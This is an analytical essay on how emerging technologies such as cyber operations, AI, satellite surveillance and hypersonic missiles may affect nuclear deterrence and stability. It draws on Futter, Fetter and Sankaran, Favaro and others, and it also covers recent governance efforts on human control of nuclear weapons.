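Computers have been part of nuclear forces from the beginning, and in the 1950s engineers developed one of the first computers specifically to defend against nuclear air attack. In the Hiroshima paper, Futter argues that nuclear systems have become more attractive targets as states have modernised and digitised them. Nuclear-armed states almost certainly keep their command networks physically separate from outside networks, but this does not fully protect them. The Stuxnet malware is thought to have crossed such a gap to reach Iran's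 nuclear facility at Natanz.

An attacker could pursue three aims. The first is to disable a weapon, or at least make its owner doubt that it will work. Futter expects this to interest mainly states, which have reason to stop a rival's missiles. The second is to cause a launch or an explosion, which he thinks would appeal more to non-state actors such as terrorists. The third is to corrupt the information that leaders rely on, by interfering with warning data or spreading false reports during a crisis. This may be the easiest because much of the information that influences leaders and the public travels outside protected military networks. In every case, the victim may struggle to identify the attacker quickly.

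#### Left-of-launch operations

Futter's "most acute concern" in this area is left-of-launch operations, which stop a missile from being fired or make it fail, for example through malware. The name comes from a timeline that places events before the launch on the left. In the Hiroshima paper, he calls these operations new but also describes them as the latest version of pre-emption, an old idea.

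His first reason for concern is timing. A defender can launch an interceptor after an enemy missile is in the air, but an attacker who wants to disable a missile with malware has to get into its systems beforehand, perhaps in peacetime. The attacker thinks of this as defence, but it begins with an intrusion into another country's nuclear forces, which could itself start a crisis if the victim discovers it.

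The intrusion could also have unintended effects. Malware might spread to systems it wasn't meant to reach, which is particularly worrying when the weapons are on high alert. Even a harmless intrusion could look like the start of an attack if the victim found it during a crisis.

Futter's third reason is that the other side cannot measure the threat. Russia can roughly estimate how many warheads American interceptors could stop and plan its forces accordingly, but it cannot count the hidden flaws that American hackers may have found in its systems. The United States could not easily reassure Russia either, because revealing a flaw would allow Russia to fix it.

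Finally, left-of-launch operations may look like a practical way to carry out a disarming strike. A state might also blackmail a rival by threatening to disable its missiles. Even a state that wanted the capability only for defence would find this hard to prove, since the same malware would serve for both attack and defence.

North Korea is the best-known possible case. Futter writes that the United States might already have tried to undermine its nuclear and missile programmes through cyber operations, citing a *New York Times* report from March 2017, but says that details are scarce. Missile tests also fail for ordinary engineering reasons, so a failed launch is poor evidence of sabotage. North Korea's leaders may also be unsure why their own missiles fail.

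Futter also raises the possibility that AI could find weaknesses in sensitive nuclear systems and help exploit them in a campaign to set back a country's nuclear capability. He presents this as a hypothetical scenario.

### What became of Futter's proposals?

In 2021 Futter wanted the European Union to lead efforts to ban autonomous nuclear-armed delivery systems. He also proposed a moratorium on hacking nuclear command and control. Governments have since made some progress on the related question of whether a human will always make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

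On 16 November 2024, the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now said something similar. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

These promises differ in scope. The American and Chinese wording covers only the decision itself, so it would allow a language model to write the assessment on which a president bases it. Britain and France have promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The word "informing" extends the promise to the kind of advice that Payne and Jensen and colleagues tested.

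On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that demands human control and oversight of all nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that these systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

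According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), no nuclear-weapon state supported the resolution, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Most of these governments already accept human control over the decision to launch, so they were probably objecting to the resolution's wider scope or to the idea of other countries supervising their nuclear forces. The United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations.

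A ban on autonomous delivery systems would need to be more specific than a promise of human control over launch. Russia could promise that a human would always decide whether to launch Poseidon and still let the torpedo steer itself for days afterwards. Futter expected a workable ban to need a very narrow definition, presumably because so many ordinary missiles also guide themselves. UN talks on autonomous weapons in general ended in November 2026 with a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from countries including the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

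Neither the UN resolution on nuclear command systems nor the statements on human control include a promise not to hack another country's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be much harder to verify than the old limits on missile defences, which each side could check by looking for the other's interceptors. Intelligence agencies would also lose a valuable source, since an intruder gathering information may be hard to distinguish from one preparing sabotage. An unverified moratorium could still be useful if it made leaders less willing to approve such operations. But a government that found an intruder in its command network would have little reason to believe that the promise still held.

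## Which risks matter most, and do other analysts agree?

Futter does not rank the dangers in his companion papers, so readers have to infer an order from what he stresses. Two of his judgements are clear. In the primer, he worries more about the combined effect of the technologies than about any one of them. In the Hiroshima paper, he no longer treats new nuclear weapons as the main thing governments have to manage, because so many of the threats to nuclear forces are now non-nuclear and some involve no physical force at all. Hypersonic missiles come fairly low in this order, as one tool among many.

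### Three missions

The Hiroshima paper sorts the technologies by three military missions: counterforce, attacks on NC3, and missile defence. Futter kept this order in a policy brief that July, but he calls the missions interlinked and does not say that the first is the worst.

Counterforce means attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. Futter thinks better sensors and faster data processing may expose launchers and submarines that were once safe, and that conventional weapons might then be able to destroy them. The use of conventional weapons matters because leaders have been reluctant to use nuclear weapons since 1945, and a conventional strike would not break that taboo, although Futter thinks the taboo may be weakening anyway.

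Attackers could target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) with accurate conventional weapons or anti-satellite weapons, as well as by hacking. Futter counts both interceptors and left-of-launch operations, which aim to stop missiles before they are launched, as missile defence.

A made-up example shows why the combination worries him. Suppose a country has 50 missile launchers, and a first strike destroys 80% of them, leaving ten. If an attack on communications stops half of those from receiving orders, five can still fire. If missile defences then stop half of the missiles fired, only two or three get through. The first strike alone would have left ten, and either of the other measures alone would have left 25.

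### Escalation that nobody intended

Futter also worries about wars that become nuclear by mistake. One cause is entanglement, the mixing of nuclear and conventional systems, which can make an attack on one look like an attack on the other. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, give the example of a war over Taiwan in which the United States might attack China's regional missiles to protect its own forces. Some of those missiles can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so China's leaders might think a disarming strike had begun.

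Escalation could also skip the usual stages. Favaro's *Weapons of Mass Distortion* (2021) describes the analyst Rebecca Hersman's idea of "wormhole" escalation, in which a crisis jumps to the nuclear level from hostile acts short of war, such as hacking or disinformation. Futter also cites this idea.

In both cases, leaders only have to believe that a disarming strike is under way. This supports Futter's advice in the primer to study pathways to nuclear use instead of separate technologies. Tracing the whole pathway in the Taiwan example shows that the danger comes from where China puts the weapons, what the United States decides to hit, and what each side knows about the other's intentions. Someone who studies missiles alone might conclude that these weapons are harmless to stability.

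### Can an attacker find hidden missiles?

Specialists disagree about how vulnerable mobile launchers and submarines are becoming. In a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that accurate missiles had largely removed the protection of hardened silos and that better sensors were now making weapons harder to hide. Sauer (2024), in *The Potentially Revolutionary Impact of Emerging and Disruptive Technologies*, quotes their warning that such changes "are eroding the foundation of nuclear deterrence". Sauer lists Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas among the sceptics; their reply to Lieber and Press, *New era or new error?*, appeared in the same journal as the 2017 article.

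After spotting a launcher, an attacker still has to recognise it, keep track of it and hit it. If all four steps each worked 90% of the time, the attacker would destroy only about 66% of the launchers (0.9⁴), and about 17 out of 50 would survive. Combining technologies therefore helps an attacker only if every step is very reliable.

Fetter and Sankaran examine these steps in detail. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30% of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but they used to be extremely expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 of them would cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and could take detailed images of a given area only 20–40% of the time. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small radar satellites for $5–10 million each. Each one surveys only about a hundredth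 as much ground per orbit as a satellite in the 2007 estimate, but hundreds or thousands of them could provide persistent coverage, which strengthens Lieber and Press's case on this point.

Recognising a launcher is harder. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that would fit inside what looked like an ordinary lorry. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that software which mistook only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. This implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. With 10,000 per launcher, there would be one false target for every real one, so an attacker would do much better against launchers confined to remote areas, where there are fewer vehicles.

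The software's estimate of its own reliability may also be wrong. In a 2021 US Air Force experiment, a program trained on images of a single missile seen at an angle had to find several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right 25% of the time but reported a 90% success rate. Current systems would probably do much better, but a rival can keep its best decoys and camouflage hidden until a war, so even an excellent program might face some that it was never tested against.

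The attacker then has to hit a launcher that can move during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range ballistic missile takes to arrive. Without updates in flight, the attacker would have to cover everywhere the launcher could have gone, which could take several dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher could leave the road. At three dozen each, 100 launchers would require 3,600 warheads, more than twice the number New START allowed each side to deploy. A conventional warhead destroys a much smaller area, so the non-nuclear strike that Futter worries about would need even better tracking.

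Submarines are even harder to find. Fetter and Sankaran consider a future quantum sensor that could detect a submarine's magnetic field from 5 km away. American missile submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres of ocean and still reach targets in Russia. A drone flying at 120 km per hour and searching a strip 10 km wide would cover 28,800 square kilometres a day, so searching the whole area every day would take about 10,000 drones in the air at all times. But such sensors could be useful in narrow passages such as the Luzon Strait, between Taiwan and the Philippines. That would matter more for China's submarines than for America's, which have better access to deep water.

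Fetter and Sankaran expect quantum navigation to become practical within 10 to 20 years, which could bring missiles to within a few metres of fixed targets. The radius of a blast grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so a missile ten times as accurate can destroy the same silo with a thousandth of the power. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that an attack on American silos with these smaller warheads might kill 10,000 to 40,000 people instead of 1 to 7 million. A leader might be more willing to consider such an attack. However, bomber bases and command posts would still require large warheads, and a full attack would kill several million people.

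Fetter and Sankaran conclude that a capable country should be able to hide its mobile forces from persistent surveillance. But they do not know whether governments will trust camouflage and decoys alone or also build more nuclear weapons. Better tracking could therefore cause an arms race even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones. Ukrainian agents had smuggled the drones into Russia in lorries and launched them close to the airfields, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, but American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about ten. The targets included Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons but Russia had been using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine.

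The attack supports one of Futter's main points, since cheap non-nuclear weapons destroyed part of a major power's nuclear-capable force. It is also a clear example of entanglement. Russia's published doctrine allows nuclear use in response to an attack on critical military sites if their loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation. Russia responded with conventional weapons instead, launching a large missile and drone attack on Ukrainian cities on 6 June that it described as retaliation for Ukrainian "terrorist acts".

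Russia's restraint is only weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis between nuclear powers. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to expect a nuclear strike to follow. Russia also still had its land-based missiles and submarines. The same attack by the United States would have been much more alarming, especially if Russia's warning satellites had failed at the same time.

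The attack is also weak evidence about whether mobile launchers or submarines can survive. The bombers were parked in the open at airfields whose locations were well known, so Ukraine did not have to search for moving targets. Russia could protect its bombers by dispersing them or building shelters. However, the attack showed that drones launched from inside a country can reach their targets with almost no warning, a danger that satellite-based studies of counterforce can miss.

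### How other experts rank the dangers

Researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam asked 400 security experts from around the world which technologies would most affect nuclear deterrence and disarmament. The experts ranked hypersonic weapons first and cyber second, according to a European Leadership Network article (2020). Their main worry about hypersonic weapons was that a country under attack would have much less time to interpret a warning and respond.

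Futter thinks people exaggerate how different hypersonic weapons are. Fetter and Sankaran go further and argue that hypersonic gliders should strengthen deterrence, because a country whose weapons can get past missile defences can be more confident of retaliating. They accept that warning time could shrink in one important case. American doctrine requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before the president can launch silo-based missiles. Even on a route that favours the radar, a Russian glider would leave about two minutes for a decision after radar confirmation, compared with 14 for an ordinary warhead. But Russia would need hundreds of gliders to threaten most American silos, and the United States could change the rule to accept confirmation from two kinds of satellite.

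Favaro's study for King's College London used a more elaborate method, in which 61 experts answered 14 questions about each of ten technologies. Of these experts, 58% came from policy and the rest from science and technology. They scored the effect each technology could have on a crisis between the United Kingdom and another nuclear power, and how easily the UK could introduce it over the next ten years. A machine-learning program then grouped technologies with similar scores. Favaro preferred this to a simple ranking because an average score would hide the different ways technologies affect a crisis.

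| Group | Technologies | Impact | Feasibility for the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distort | Deepfakes; jamming satellites or faking their signals | Higher | Higher |
| Compress | Hypersonic missiles; robot swarms; anti-satellite missiles; close approaches to satellites; AI-powered cyber operations | Higher | Lower |
| Thwart | Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | Lower | Lower |
| Illuminate | AI and small satellites for intelligence and surveillance | Lower | Higher |

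The experts worried most about the "distort" group. This partly agrees with Futter, who treats false information as one way to undermine NC3, but the experts' emphasis on deepfakes has held up better than his brief mention of them.

Hypersonic missiles rank lower in Favaro's study than in the Rotterdam survey mainly because she also asked about feasibility, and only for Britain. Her experts still gave the missiles a high score for impact. Russia and China reportedly had hypersonic gliders already, so experts asked about those countries would probably have rated the missiles as more urgent.

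Favaro disagrees more seriously with Futter about surveillance, which she gives a low score. Her label for it, "illuminate", reflects how better information can help leaders in a crisis. But a satellite that reassures a government may also help it target another country's launchers. Favaro acknowledges that her method leaves out countermeasures and scores technologies one at a time, although they will probably be most disruptive in combination. A technology that is dangerous mainly as part of a first strike would therefore tend to score too low.

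She also warns that experts can repeat hype, and this applies to the Rotterdam survey too. Both studies measure what experts believe. That is useful if officials share those beliefs, but polling experts cannot establish whether a glider is harder to detect or a submarine easier to find.

### Could the effect be revolutionary?

Tom Sauer, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, agrees with Futter that it is more useful to assess disruptive technologies together than separately. He argues that these technologies could help make nuclear weapons obsolete. In his view, they expose warning systems, command systems and the weapons themselves to attack, which makes relying on nuclear deterrence more dangerous.

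Sauer also thinks advanced conventional weapons could replace nuclear weapons as a deterrent. An opponent may doubt that a government would use a nuclear weapon, because it would kill so many civilians. A precise conventional missile does less harm to civilians, so threatening to use one is more believable. Governments that now see no alternative to nuclear weapons might then be more willing to give them up.

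This argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that nuclear forces will become much more vulnerable, which Fetter and Sankaran doubt for submarines and mobile missiles. It also assumes that governments will respond by turning away from nuclear weapons, but they may rely on them more. Williams (2024), in *The nuclear order and emerging technologies*, points out that Russia has relied more on nuclear weapons because it sees its conventional forces as weaker than NATO's. She expects states whose nuclear forces become vulnerable to improve them, as long as those states depend on nuclear weapons for their security.

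In *Mapping The Emerging Strategic Stability And Arms Control Landscape*, Futter (2022) also takes seriously the hopeful possibility that non-nuclear weapons might replace nuclear ones in some roles, or discourage new countries from acquiring a nuclear force that others could easily disable. He presents this as a more radical alternative to arms control, while Sauer makes it central to his argument.

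### Does politics come before technology?

Futter gives politics the most weight, but in his Hiroshima paper he also describes innovation as central to the challenge to the nuclear order. The dispute is therefore about how much technology limits governments' choices.

Britain's decision to raise its limit on nuclear warheads shows how hard it is to separate political choices from technological pressure. In 2021 the government abandoned a planned ceiling of 180 and set a new one of 260, citing "technological and doctrinal threats" among its reasons. Technology may have driven the change, but as Futter notes about American weapons programmes, the reasons governments give for buying weapons are not necessarily the causes, and domestic pressures often matter too.

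The growth of commercial satellites is a harder case for Futter. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the world launched about 100 satellites a year between 2000 and 2010 and more than 2,800 in 2023, mainly for commercial uses such as communications and imaging. As a side effect, these satellites may make mobile missile launchers easier to track, which can worry the launchers' owners even if no government has decided to threaten them.

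A government would still have to buy the images, connect them to its weapons and plan an attack, as Futter could reply. But Russian or Chinese officials cannot reliably observe those decisions, so they have to plan for what a hostile government might do with the satellites they can see. Capabilities that nobody built for military reasons can therefore put leaders under pressure. Futter's claim is more convincing for Golden Dome, which began with a presidential order, than for technologies that companies develop for their own customers.

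Futter's claim that political mechanisms can reduce the risks could be right even if technology caused much of the problem. Williams shows how difficult those mechanisms can be to use. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have held regular talks since 2009, but these stalled in 2018 after Russia poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Britain. In 2022 the treaty's members drafted a commitment to reduce the nuclear risks of new technologies, but Russia blocked the document that contained it.

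Fetter and Sankaran are much more interested in engineering than Futter is, but they also conclude that governments have to manage their political differences to manage the technological competition. By July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Futter expected less from such political efforts. He still wrote that political decisions ultimately drive the risks, but he thought the world might have to accept a temporary halt to nuclear reductions.
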